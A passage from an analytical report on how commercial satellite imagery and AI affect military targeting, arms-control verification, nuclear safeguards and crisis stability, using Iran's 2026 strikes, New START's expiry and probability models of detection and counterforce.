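Iran had few places to watch. If the Guards photographed 20 bases of 25 km² each every day, they would have 500 km² of imagery to search. Counting and identifying aircraft takes longer than spotting air-defence sites, but even at 150 km² an hour, a tenth of the Missouri students' speed, one analyst would finish in under three and a half hours. CGEarthEye would take about five minutes, plus the time a person needed to check its results.

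A few hours matter more if the aircraft are about to leave than if the target is a building and the next picture is a day away. The Guards had also run their own imaging satellites for years, so they presumably had people who could interpret the pictures. AI would have helped far more in searching the whole region for launchers or radars that had moved, but the leaked logs list known bases, ports and plants.

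### Labels on public maps

Vandermeersch offered a simpler explanation in November 2026, in the Bellingcat article that matched a wrecked gym to a satellite picture. Google Maps and similar services have dozens of labels on US bases in the region, marking headquarters, accommodation, gyms and fuel points. At Camp Buehring in Kuwait, Iranian strikes destroyed a labelled headquarters building, gym and self-help facility. Bellingcat checked the headquarters label by comparing the flagpoles and layout in a photograph published by the US military with the satellite view.

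Fitness apps were another public source besides labels. A Sky News investigation, described by Task & Purpose (2026), found that hundreds of service members in the Middle East were still sharing their exercise routes on them. According to Vandermeersch, Reuters had also reported that US officials believed someone was using commercial location data to target troops.

Vandermeersch's experts said only that such information could have helped and that Iran would have had other intelligence too. The article examines four of the largest and most heavily damaged bases and matches labels to buildings that Iran hit. Showing that the labels guided the strikes would also require counting the labelled buildings that Iran did not hit and the unlabelled buildings that it did hit. If Iran hit both kinds equally often, the labels would not explain its choice of targets. Headquarters and housing are also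 obvious targets, so an attacker without map labels might have picked the same buildings.

Map labels can explain how Iran located buildings, but not most of its other targets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Iranian attacks also hit Patriot air-defence equipment at three bases, fuel storage bladders at three, and radars of the THAAD missile-defence system in Jordan and the United Arab Emirates. Crews can move much of this equipment, and an undated map label does not show whether it is still there.

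| Target | Public maps | What a recent sharp image adds | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, gym or housing | Position, often the use | Signs that people still use it; damage afterwards | Very little |
| Parked aircraft | The parking area | Which aircraft are there that day | Saves some counting time |
| Air-defence radar or launcher | Seldom anything | Its position when the picture was taken | A faster search if it has moved |

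Public maps also cannot show whether a strike succeeded, but Iran could see this in its own sharp pictures. A commander with that information can fire again after a miss or save the next missile for another target after a hit.

### Access, speed and skill in this case

Access fell the most of the three barriers to satellite intelligence. The Guards obtained a satellite with half-metre pixels for $36.6 million, along with a ground network that their enemies could not easily attack. Chinese and probably Russian suppliers provided more images. The leaked contract and logs support the finding on access better than any other in the case. China has issued only a general denial. The sharp damage pictures that Iran released are consistent with the documents, although other satellites could have taken them.

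Speed became less of a barrier but remained one. The recorded intervals are a day or more: daily pictures of Prince Sultan, Russian surveys some days before a strike, and damage images within three days of the July attack. This was fast enough for housing, hangars and aircraft that return to the same parking area, but much too slow for a convoy on the road.

There is little evidence that AI lowered the skill barrier for Iran. MizarVision's labels were free to anyone, and if the Defense Intelligence Agency's assessment is right, they saved Iranian analysts some work. But the agency has released no example of a strike that depended on them. CGEarthEye's role is conjecture. Even without AI, the Guards would have had their satellite and a list of large bases at well-known locations, and reading the images would have taken a few hours a day.

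## Verifying arms agreements from space

Governments have used satellites to check arms agreements since 1972. Sharp images can show whether a state has built more missile silos than it promised, and the same kind of image helped Iran choose targets on American bases. Commercial images and AI now let more people check these agreements, at a time when inspectors have lost access to Russian missile bases and Iranian uranium plants.

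### What a verifier has to establish

In an arms agreement, a state may promise to stay within numerical limits, declare all its sites, or stop certain activities. Overhead images are good evidence of whether it is keeping some of these promises, but they are nearly useless for checking others.

| Promise | What an image can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A maximum number of missile silos | Each silo, and the digging before it | Whether a missile is inside |
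| A maximum number of mobile launchers or bombers | Those parked in the open, often with their type | Those indoors or on patrol |
| A maximum number of warheads on missiles | Nothing while the missile is closed | How many there are, and whether they are nuclear |
| No undeclared sites | New buildings, fences, roads and heaps of earth | Sites underground or in ordinary buildings |
| No uranium enriched to weapons grade | Traffic, heat, new roofs | What the machines inside produce |

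Silos are the easiest to verify. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists and Princeton University, estimates that about 1,100 cubic metres of earth were dug out for one US Minuteman silo. Spread a metre deep, that earth would cover some 120 pixels in Planet's daily 3 m images. Bombers are harder to verify if the agreement covers only some of them. Nuclear-capable B-52s differ from the others by a fin on each side of the fuselage. Each fin is about 30 cm long, the width of one pixel in the sharpest commercial images.

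### National technical means, 1972 to 2026

National technical means are the satellites and sensors a state uses to check that others keep a treaty. The phrase first appeared in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Krepon (2010), in *National Blindness & National Technical Means*, calls it a polite name for spy satellites. Under Article XII, each side could use its satellites to check the other, and neither could interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what they were meant to check. The SALT I agreement of the same year, which limited missile launchers, repeated the wording.

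*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) compares SALT I with similar talks on a freeze that failed in 1964, and attributes the difference to satellites, which by the 1970s could count silos without the other side's help. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, signed in 1979, but both countries observed it until 1986 and checked each other with satellites, intercepted signals and human sources.

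The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of small missiles on mobile launchers that could move at night. Satellites alone could not verify the ban, so the negotiators added inspections on the ground. New START, which took effect in 2011, combined satellites, inspections, regular data exchanges and notices of movements. It allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers in total, and 1,550 deployed warheads.

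Russia suspended its part in New START in February 2023, and the United States stopped sharing its own data in response. In January 2025 the US State Department still had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. Morić and Korda conclude that remote monitoring can detect major violations for at least two years after inspections end, even without cooperation. The State Department's assessment is weaker evidence about small violations, and the department could also draw on secret sources that commercial satellites can't replace.

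New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow and Washington were not talking when those six months ended. Russia had offered to keep the main limits, and the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) notes that no nuclear arms control agreement is now in force anywhere.

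### What inspectors could count

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and the host showed them its front section under a cover. The inspectors counted the bumps, one for each re-entry vehicle (the cone that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere), and compared the total with the declaration. They could also use radiation detectors to check objects the host said were not nuclear, read identity tags, and look inside any structure big enough to hold a limited weapon. Earlier treaties counted each missile as carrying a fixed number of warheads. Under New START, the two countries reported the number each missile actually carried, as the Arms Control Association's *Deter and Downsize* explains.

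Satellite images can't show what is under a silo lid or distinguish a warhead from a dummy. Even at close range, inspectors would need special equipment to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design. In one method under study, they pass a beam of photons through the object and into a foil, then measure the photons that the foil's atomic nuclei emit in response.

Inspections also had gaps. Each one covered the warheads on a single missile. The host had an hour before it had to lock down the base, and US inspectors saw Russia use the time to move mobile launchers out. Nobody inspected warheads in storage, and the treaty did not cover Russia's 1,000 to 2,000 shorter-range nuclear weapons. Morić and Korda say that inspections rarely uncover violations directly, and that a refusal to cooperate or explain is a better sign of cheating.

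### Opening launchers on request

Morić and Korda propose using what they call "cooperative technical means" to check nuclear forces without inspectors. States would first return to New START's limits, resume exchanging data and promise again not to interfere with satellites. Then they would show their weapons to each other's satellites.

For a silo, the inspecting side would choose the launcher and a time window, and the host would open the lid while the satellite passed. A submarine would surface in port and open its hatches. So that warheads could be counted, the host would take off the missile's nose cover and leave the re-entry vehicles in view. The count would be an upper limit, since some of the vehicles might be dummies. States that found this check too intrusive could instead agree to count a fixed number of warheads for each missile.

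Commercial satellites may not be sharp enough to verify arms agreements. In a 30 cm image of open submarine tubes, Morić and Korda could not tell whether five bumps were missile canisters or protective seals. Government satellites are sharper. A picture of an Iranian launch site that President Trump posted in 2019 showed that at least one type of US satellite has a resolution of about 10 cm. The inspected country could help by painting the missile's cover a bright colour, lighting the silo or putting a radar reflector in an empty silo. To cheat, it could put an inflatable dummy in the silo, or a cover that makes a loaded silo look empty.

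AI would be used in two steps. First, radar satellites would watch air bases in all weather, and software would find, classify and count the bombers. Then, when the sky cleared, the system would direct a high-resolution optical satellite to read codes painted on the aircraft, so that the inspecting side could compare each bomber's position with its declared base. If a legible character needs about 5 by 7 pixels, it must measure 1.5 m by 2.1 m to be read in a 30 cm image. That fits on a bomber's wing, but a mobile launcher 3 m wide has room for only a short code, and Morić and Korda suggest simpler marks where space is limited.

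Software would also compare radar images of the roads around warhead stores and raise an alert when the coherence between them fell, which would suggest that vehicles had passed. The host could make traffic easier to detect by covering the roads with compacted sand or laying metal chains across them. Concrete blocks in front of the bunker doors would force anyone removing weapons to bring in heavy equipment. Morić and Korda illustrate the aircraft counting at one Russian air base, which shows that the method can work but gives little evidence of how often it would miss a bomber. They also accept that satellites would miss the movement of a few warheads.

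### How many launchers to open

The inspecting side would open only a sample of launchers, so a cheater might escape by luck. Suppose a state has N launchers, d of them breach its declaration, and the inspecting side picks n at random. The chance of catching at least one breach is

P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 100 launchers, 5 breaches and 20 opened, the state escapes only if all five breaches are among the 80 launchers that stay closed:

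P = 1 − (80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96) = 1 − 0.32 = 0.68

So the inspecting side has a 68% chance of catching at least one. The table shows other cases for 100 launchers.

| Breaches | 10 opened | 20 opened | 45 opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 45% |
| 5 | 42% | 68% | 95% |
| 10 | 67% | 90% | Over 99% |

A single extra missile would probably escape detection, but it would also give the cheater little advantage. Breaches are more likely to be caught the longer they last. If the same five remain for a second round of 20, the chance of catching at least one by then is 90%. Remote checks would also disturb a base less than visits do, so states might accept more of them than New START's limit of ten visits a year at bases with deployed weapons.

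The host must not have time to correct a breach after learning which launchers it has to open. A 2000 study by Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that loading a Russian SS-18 missile takes about 12 hours, so the host should have less time than that to open the launchers. The formula also assumes that every image gives a clear answer. If analysts or software recognise a breach only 80% of the time, 20 openings give a 59% chance of detecting one instead of 68%. The sample comes from the declared launchers, so opening more of them would not reveal a missile at an undeclared site.

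### Nuclear safeguards from a distance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, has the most experience with undeclared sites. Its safeguards are checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. In 2024, it carried out more than 3,000 checks in the field at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. But *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that the agency has no comprehensive way of its own to find undeclared facilities, and that tips from national intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable. Many states have signed an extra agreement, called an "additional protocol", that gives the agency more power to investigate. The agency does not report that a state without one is free of undeclared facilities.

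Iran has become an unplanned test of monitoring without access. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) withdrew its inspectors. IAEA (2025) reported that the agency was following the sites through commercial satellite images and open sources. According to IAEA (2026), the agency told Iran in February 2026 that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Iran kept uranium there enriched up to 60%, and weapons need about 90%. The images could not show what the vehicles carried.

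Iran also put roofs over bombed buildings at Natanz and Isfahan. UNB's *Satellite images show new activity at Iran nuclear sites amid protest tensions* cites analysts who thought the roofs were meant to block the view from space. In November 2026 the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared but not let it inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant* reports that the agency did not know exactly where the plant was. After 17 months, satellite images had shown traffic and building work, but the agency could not determine from them how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was.

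Machine learning does not change that limit, though it can save the agency's analysts time. In the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the safeguards department lists an AI initiative called "SGAi" among its strategic projects and asks member states for help using radar, thermal and hyperspectral satellite data. It also wants better tools for random sampling and for estimating the chance of detection, which is the same problem as choosing which launchers to open. According to Morić and Korda, the agency already compares the phase of successive radar images to detect activity between passes.

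AI may be easier to apply first to footage from cameras inside declared plants than to satellite images, because the cameras record the same scene for months and the normal pattern is known. *FATCAT* describes multimodal foundation models that help people review this footage by searching for similar images. At a 2025 workshop summarised in the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, experts said that AI was already speeding up the review of surveillance footage. They advised the agency to build its own tests for satellite image analysis, since general benchmarks are a poor measure of performance on nuclear sites. They concluded that AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions.

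### Recognising nuclear sites from few examples

The world has too few nuclear sites to train a detector in the usual way. *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) started with nuclear power plants, which are large and public. After removing blurred and poor images, the researchers had 202 pictures of 185 plants, while DIOR, a public detection benchmark, has more than a hundred times as many images. Enrichment plants are rarer, and a hidden one may look like a warehouse.

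The researchers trained image generators on the 202 pictures. The generators could supply synthetic pictures for training detectors, with varied seasons, angles and surroundings, but these can't show a kind of site that was missing from the originals. The same technique can also produce forgeries. The workshop experts recommended trying synthetic data and checking it against real cases.

Other researchers train models partly on labeled images of ordinary buildings. *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets* combined images of well-known nuclear complexes with a public dataset and trained a model to outline artificial structures. The model found most of the structures of interest, with some false positives. This should reduce an analyst's work at a known complex, but outlining a building does not reveal its purpose, and a search for unknown sites would also turn up thousands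 of similar industrial buildings.

Heat could help identify a working reactor, because the reactor warms its cooling water. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports early promise from combining thermal images with AI, but says detection without human help remains difficult when a state hides the signs. It also warns that verification agencies struggle to adopt new detection tools, which may give states that want to hide something a temporary advantage.

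### Watching a ceasefire

Ceasefires involve faster events and vaguer promises. In late June 2026, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding. By 12 July, satellite images analysed by CNN and the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, suggested new construction at several Iranian nuclear sites. Statement's *Satellite Images Suggest Iran Rebuilding Nuclear Sites* (2026) reports that nobody could confirm the purpose of the work, so the images raised doubts about Iran's compliance without settling them. By then the United States had resumed its attacks.

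Satellite images are more useful for monitoring a ceasefire when it forbids something visible. The New York Times could count buildings destroyed in Gaza after the October 2025 ceasefire because a demolished building is still demolished when the next satellite passes. Satellites could also help monitor a ban on heavy weapons near a front line if the weapons stay in place, but they would often miss a gun that leaves after an hour or two. Rifle fire leaves no trace that an image could show, and monitors on the ground would still have to find out who fired first.

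### Counting chips from above

Some proposals to limit AI by treaty would have verifiers watch data centres, the buildings that house the chips developers use to train models. A big one is easy to find because it needs a substation, rows of cooling equipment and months of construction, but estimating what is inside is harder.

Suppose an analyst estimates from the cooling equipment that a site can remove 300 MW of heat, give or take 25%. If each chip, with its share of other equipment, uses 1 to 2 kW, the site could hold from about 110,000 to 375,000 chips. Knowing the type of chip would narrow the range, but the roof hides the chips. A half-empty hall looks the same as a full one unless thermal images show the difference.

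Such estimates could support a limit on the total size of a site but not a ban on training a particular kind of model, because chips that train a model look the same from orbit as chips that answer users' questions. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests that the remaining difficulty is finding hidden chips. If the IAEA needs intelligence tips to find hidden nuclear plants, a verifier of AI limits would probably need them to find chips spread among ordinary commercial buildings.

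### Good enough to verify, good enough to attack

A state may refuse inspection because it is cheating, or because it fears that the inspecting side will use the information to attack it. Coe and Vaynman build a model around this problem. One state is tempted to arm in secret, and the other has some chance of noticing. Leaving out the discount for future gains, the first state keeps a deal without any inspections if

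[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of arming. G is what the cheater gains from the new weapons. S is the total both sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most the cheater can lose if the deal collapses. The left side is the expected punishment for cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

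If λ is 0.1, S is 5, G is 40 and k is 1, the deal holds only when τ is at least 0.56, so a state whose satellites detect 70% of such attempts needs no inspections. A state whose satellites detect only 40% needs the other side to open up, which may also reveal weaknesses. If the other side could safely allow only enough access to raise τ to 0.5, no level of openness would satisfy both sides.

The pattern fits several cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count. They did not limit aircraft or armies, because Britain feared inspectors would discover how weak its defences were. In the INF talks, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded it could not accept them itself. The final treaty allowed narrower access, including a sensor at one factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing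 details of the permitted ones.

A state's refusal to allow inspections is hard to interpret during a conflict, because a state that fears attack may refuse whether or not it is hiding weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service, partly because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Officials in Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Iran now also objects on security grounds, saying that talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while it faces the threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026).

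New sensors ease the problem when they make a breach easier to detect and reveal little else. Opening a silo gives away little because the other side already knows where it is. But the problem gets worse when the data that prove compliance also locate forces that survive by hiding. Morić and Korda would let crews remove the markings from mobile launchers when they leave on patrol. They also look forward to continuous observation of all traffic around warhead stores, but satellites that can do this might also track the launchers.

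Better AI detection software lets a state check more from its own images, without asking for access, but the same software can search for air-defence sites as easily as for undeclared silos. AI could instead limit what the inspecting state sees, as the INF factory sensor did, if the host's system reported only the number of bombers at a base and withheld the image. The inspecting state would then have to trust a count it could not check.

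Domestic politics also affects how much monitoring rivals accept. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that upheaval such as a change of leader can make agreements possible. Rivals that already relied on informal understandings then tend to choose light monitoring as a hedge, while those that expected deception take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

### Who would trust an AI finding

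An accusation of cheating can end a treaty, so the accused state will look for reasons to reject it, and it can find several if the accusation relies on software. One is the risk of false alarms. Suppose one state in ten cheats as in the sampling example, and the software recognises 80% of the breaches it is shown but also mistakes 2% of compliant launchers for breaches. In an honest state, a round of 20 openings would produce at least one false accusation about a third of the time. Only about one in five rounds that raised an alarm would involve a state that was cheating.

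If the inspecting side asks to see each flagged launcher again and the errors are independent, 87% of the rounds with a confirmed alarm would involve a cheater. But the errors may not be independent, since a tarpaulin that caused an error on the first pass might still be there on the second. A cheater could also remove the evidence between passes. An alarm is therefore better treated as a reason to ask questions than as proof of cheating. New START had a joint commission where the two sides could raise such questions in private, and Morić and Korda want a new agreement to have one too.

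People also disagree about satellite images when no AI is involved. The United States bombed Iran's Fordow plant in 2025. GEOAI (2026), a research group at Lebanon's national remote sensing centre, found that several new radar analyses of the site were questionable or unclear about their methods, and published its own analysis in reply. Neutral experts could settle such a dispute only if they had the original images and the full method. For an AI finding, they would also need the model and its error rates on similar sites.

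Commercial images make verification easier, because a government can publish them without revealing what its spy satellites can do. They may also help states that have no satellites. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted after SALT II that many such states found it highly unsatisfactory to depend on the monitoring systems, or "national technical means", of a few, and would have preferred an international system. A government that buys its own images can check what a stronger one tells it, though it would still have to rule out forgery.

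The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington usually avoids calling out violations in order to protect the negotiating process. If so, more accurate detection would change little. By contrast, Krepon faulted New START's critics for calling its monitoring too weak while trying to defeat the treaties that allowed inspections and protected satellites.

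## Effects on deterrence and crisis stability

Under nuclear deterrence, a state holds back from attacking because it expects terrible retaliation. A crisis is stable when neither side would gain much by striking first, and unstable when each side fears losing its weapons if it waits. Better satellite images and faster analysis could make a crisis more or less stable, because they can help an attacker find missiles and help a defender see an attack coming. Gottemoeller (2021) reports in *The Standstill Conundrum* that a review at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found a counter-argument for every argument about how new technologies affect stability.

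### The argument that nuclear forces are becoming vulnerable

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known case for danger in 2017. International Security's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* summarises it, and it has four steps:

1. Deterrence requires weapons that can survive a first strike and retaliate.
2. States have protected their weapons by hardening them in silos, hiding them, or having many of them.
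3. Accurate warheads now defeat hardening, better sensors are eroding concealment, and arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War.
4. A counterforce attack, meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before use, is therefore more likely to succeed. This tempts the stronger side in a crisis and frightens the weaker one.

The evidence on hardening is the strongest. In 1985 a warhead from a US submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo, and by 2017 about 90%. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, gives figures for pairs of warheads from the land-based Minuteman III missile: 79% in 1985 and about 96% now. If each warhead independently has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n warheads succeeds is

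1 − (1 − p)^n

If two warheads together have a 96% chance of destroying a silo, and each succeeds or fails independently, then each has an 80% chance, and adding a third would raise the combined chance to 99.2%. In an attack on 200 silos, the average number of survivors would fall from 8 to 1.6. Planners used to stop at two warheads per silo because the first explosions could destroy warheads arriving later. Press says improved accuracy has greatly reduced this problem.

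Press also argues that accurate conventional weapons undermine arms control. If a treaty cuts each side from 400 silos to 100 but doesn't limit conventional missiles, an attacker with 800 suitable ones can aim eight at each silo instead of two.

None of this involves commercial images or AI, because silos do not move and governments have mapped them from orbit for decades. AI matters for finding forces that hide. Press argues that it helps analysts pick out launchers and submarines from background noise, and that it will improve as developers train it on more examples. Yet in 2017 Lieber and Press called finding mobile forces "a major challenge". They analysed sensor coverage of North Korea's road network, but Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, points out that they conceded in a footnote that the result does not apply to countries as large as Russia and China. For submarines they relied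 on Cold War data, which show how vulnerable Soviet boats were then, so it remains uncertain how vulnerable submarines are now.

Press answers that sceptics tend to test each sensor alone, whereas US forces hunt with many sensors together, learn an opponent's habits in peacetime, watch the places its patrols must pass, and practise following them. This is a fair criticism of studies that model only radar satellites, but it is hard to check, since Press accepts that only a few offices in the Pentagon can measure the actual balance.

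### Finding a force and destroying all of it

An attacker has to destroy nearly every weapon, because even a few that survive could still destroy cities. If the attacker has the same independent chance q of finding and destroying each of N launchers, the chance of destroying them all is q^N.

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each | Average survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
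| 10 | 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100 | 80% | 20 | Practically zero |
| 100 | 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 37% |

An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each launcher would probably disarm a state with ten launchers and almost certainly fail against one with a hundred. Better sensors therefore threaten new and small nuclear powers long before they threaten Russia or China. Missile defence adds to the danger for small forces. If five missiles survived and defences had an 80% chance of stopping each one, they would stop all five about a third of the time.

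Tracking failures are probably not independent across launchers, because cloud, jamming or a decoy would spoil the tracking of many at once. Suppose the system finds every launcher on 95% of days and none on the rest. It still finds 95% of launchers on average, but the chance of finding all 100 rises from 0.6% under independence to 95%, and on the remaining days all 100 survive. An attacker would have to know which kind of day it was, and peacetime practice may not reveal a deception that the other side is saving for war.

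Experts also disagree about how strong the threat of retaliation must be to deter an attack. Press describes optimists who think that a small chance of losing a couple of cities is enough, and pessimists who want retaliation to be certain even against a desperate enemy. Nearly all nuclear states apply the pessimists' standard to their own forces. China was long the exception, but it is now building a larger arsenal that is harder to destroy. A government may therefore expand its forces in response to a vulnerability that no rational attacker would exploit.

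According to Ludvik, no crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power capable of a first strike has ended in a disarming attack. Ludvik mainly credits conventional deterrence, but also alliances, norms and geography. This record is reassuring, but leaders who considered such attacks strongly preferred conventional weapons, which are now much more capable of carrying them out.

### If sensors can find mobile missiles

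Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, considers the possibility that nuclear forces can no longer be hidden at all. She expects the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to stay in the race for sensors and AI, and therefore to lose the ability to hide missiles and submarines at roughly the same time, in the early to mid-2040s. She calls this "transparency parity". These states would then be under pressure to use their retaliatory weapons quickly or lose them, as they are with missiles in silos.

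Gottemoeller raises the main objection to her own premise. Targeting a large mobile force in real time would be "extraordinarily difficult", defenders can use new technology for decoys and concealment, and an attacker would have to fire from scattered platforms at almost the same moment. The tracking studies support this objection, since a launcher can drive a long way during a missile's flight. She still expects governments to plan for the worst, as the United States has done for almost 70 years without knowing how vulnerable it really was.

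The assumption that all states will lose concealment together is weaker. The United States had a large lead in commercial imaging satellites in 2021, and India, Pakistan and North Korea are outside her main comparison. Even among the five, one state may be able to find the others' forces several years before they can find its own. Until any parity was reached, its rivals would have reason to fear an attack and to move or launch first.

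Gottemoeller also suggests that equal vulnerability might be stabilising. During the Cold War, mutual vulnerability meant that cities were exposed but enough weapons to retaliate were safe. If the weapons are exposed too, the outcome depends on how many warheads each missile carries. Suppose two states each have 100 missiles in known positions, and two warheads destroy a missile 96% of the time. With three warheads per missile, a state that fires 67 missiles can aim two warheads at every opposing missile. It would keep 33 missiles, and its opponent would keep about four. With one warhead per missile, firing all 100 missiles, two at each target, would destroy about 48, leaving the attacker with none and the victim with 52. Parity would therefore be very dangerous with three warheads per missile and fairly safe with one.

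She proposes that nuclear states agree not to target each other's retaliatory forces, exchange more information about them, and consider limits on weapons and technology. A promise not to target these forces is hard to verify because target lists are stored on computers. Information exchanges may be easier to check, and the sensors that put these forces at risk could help monitor some of the limits.

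Peters (2026) draws the opposite policy lesson in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation. Peters argues that any two of the United States, Russia and China could together achieve first-strike superiority over the third, and wants Washington to abandon mutual vulnerability and build strike options and missile defences. The two-against-one arithmetic is sound if the two coordinate, but that is a big assumption. Additional American strike weapons would also give Moscow and Beijing more reason to fear for their own forces.

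### Pressure to disperse or launch early

A state that fears for its launchers may send them out of their bases early in a crisis. Its rival will see the empty garages and have to guess why. Suppose the rival puts the chance of a planned attack at 10%. A state planning to attack would certainly disperse, and a merely frightened one would do so half the time. After seeing the dispersal, the rival should raise its estimate to

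0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 18%

That may be enough to make the rival disperse as well, which the first state will also see. The Cold War strategist Thomas Schelling called this loop the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Gavin (2026) describes the effects of new technologies as uncertain and potentially destabilising, and draws lessons about them from Schelling's work.

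Vulnerability also lowers the level of proof a leader needs before launching. Let M be the cost of launching on a false alarm and W the cost of waiting through a real attack. Launching looks better once the leader's estimate of the chance that the attack is real passes

M / (M + W)

If M is nine times W, the threshold is 90%. If better sensors reduce the number of weapons that would survive, and W triples as a result, the threshold drops to 75%. Leaders do not calculate like this, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

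Fear of tracking can do this damage even if nobody can track the launchers. Press notes a debate about whether AI will help hiders deceive sensors as much as it helps searchers. He adds that even sceptics of AI tracking accept that the people who run nuclear forces will be less confident that those forces can survive.

Press thinks states can relieve the pressure without adopting a launch-on-warning policy. An attacker faces several problems at once against a force with both mobile and hardened weapons, and an attack on one part may warn the rest. The owner of such a force also does not have to assume the worst about every ambiguous sign. Press values weapons that a state can visibly put on alert, such as bombers, because dispersing them signals to the other side that the crisis has become serious. This helps only if the other side interprets the signal correctly.

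Faster software could either increase or reduce the time leaders spend thinking about a warning. If a warning arrives 30 minutes before impact and analysts need 15 minutes to interpret it, software that takes one minute gives leaders 29 minutes to decide instead of 15. They could use the extra time to check the warning, or they could accept the software's answer at once, as the officer who rapidly approved Maven's suggestions did. Accepting it at once is dangerous because most alarms about rare events are false, as in the search for missile launchers. A system that raised a false alarm one day in 100 would produce about 36 false alarms in a decade, compared with perhaps one real warning.

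### Weaker states and armed groups

Cheap images might also encourage attacks by actors that could not previously find their targets. The Middle East Forum, an advocacy think tank, cites the June 2025 fighting between Iran and Israel to argue that any actor with the money, including armed groups, can now buy imagery. This would make war more likely only if the actor also had weapons that could reach the target and the images affected whether it attacked.

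Iran's 2026 campaign meets the first of these conditions, because Iran had the missiles, but probably not the second, because Iran began hitting US bases only after an American attack. Images therefore increased US losses but did not start the war. The prospect of such losses did not deter Washington.

Images can also help a weaker state defend itself. Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a Ukrainian minister asked commercial satellite companies for sharp images "in real time", according to CNAS's *Boots on the Ground, Eyes in the Sky* (2022). If such help lets weaker states hold out longer, future attackers should expect a harder war. Armed groups differ because they often have no capital or army that a victim can threaten in return. Better images help them strike without making them easier to deter.

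### Public exposure and the room to back down

Leaders can settle a dispute quietly if the public does not know about it. The Kennedy administration kept the first days of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis secret because only the government had the photographs, as Erik Lin-Greenberg and Theo Milonopoulos recall in Good Authority, a political science site. With commercial images, the argument goes, outsiders will reveal a provocation and voters will demand a tough response, making it harder for leaders to compromise.

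*Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos, 2021) tested the middle step with survey experiments. Lin-Greenberg's course slides, *Information Disclosure*, describe the design. The researchers surveyed 2,067 Americans online in January 2020. In one experiment, respondents read that the president had accused a rival country of speeding up its nuclear weapons work and preparing to test a missile that could reach the United States. In the scenario, the CIA, Planet or the Brookings Institution, a think tank, then released images that confirmed or contradicted the president. A second experiment tested images that revealed something the government had not acknowledged.

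Commercial images shifted opinion and, depending on what they showed, strengthened or weakened the effect of government information. Lin-Greenberg lists demands for more hawkish action among the consequences. Respondents rated US intelligence as more capable than commercial firms (3.77 against 3.29 out of 5) but also more politicised (3.16 against 2.89 out of 4). This may help explain why a private company's images can compete with a government's.

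The experiments show that exposure can change what the public wants, but they do not measure whether leaders then escalate. Respondents read about an unnamed country on a single occasion, with no rival politicians arguing over the images. The sample also had too few people with higher incomes and too many veterans. The effect can also reduce tension, since images that contradict a president's warning should weaken support for acting on it.

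The 2021 discovery of China's missile silos provides a real case to compare with the survey. Although it was a dramatic revelation about a rival, US Strategic Command simply endorsed the findings on Twitter. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos suggest that the US government may have kept quiet earlier to protect its sources or to avoid pressure to take a harder line. Governments may also cancel covert operations that they expect satellites to expose, which would remove some provocations.

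### Surprise attack and the statistical evidence

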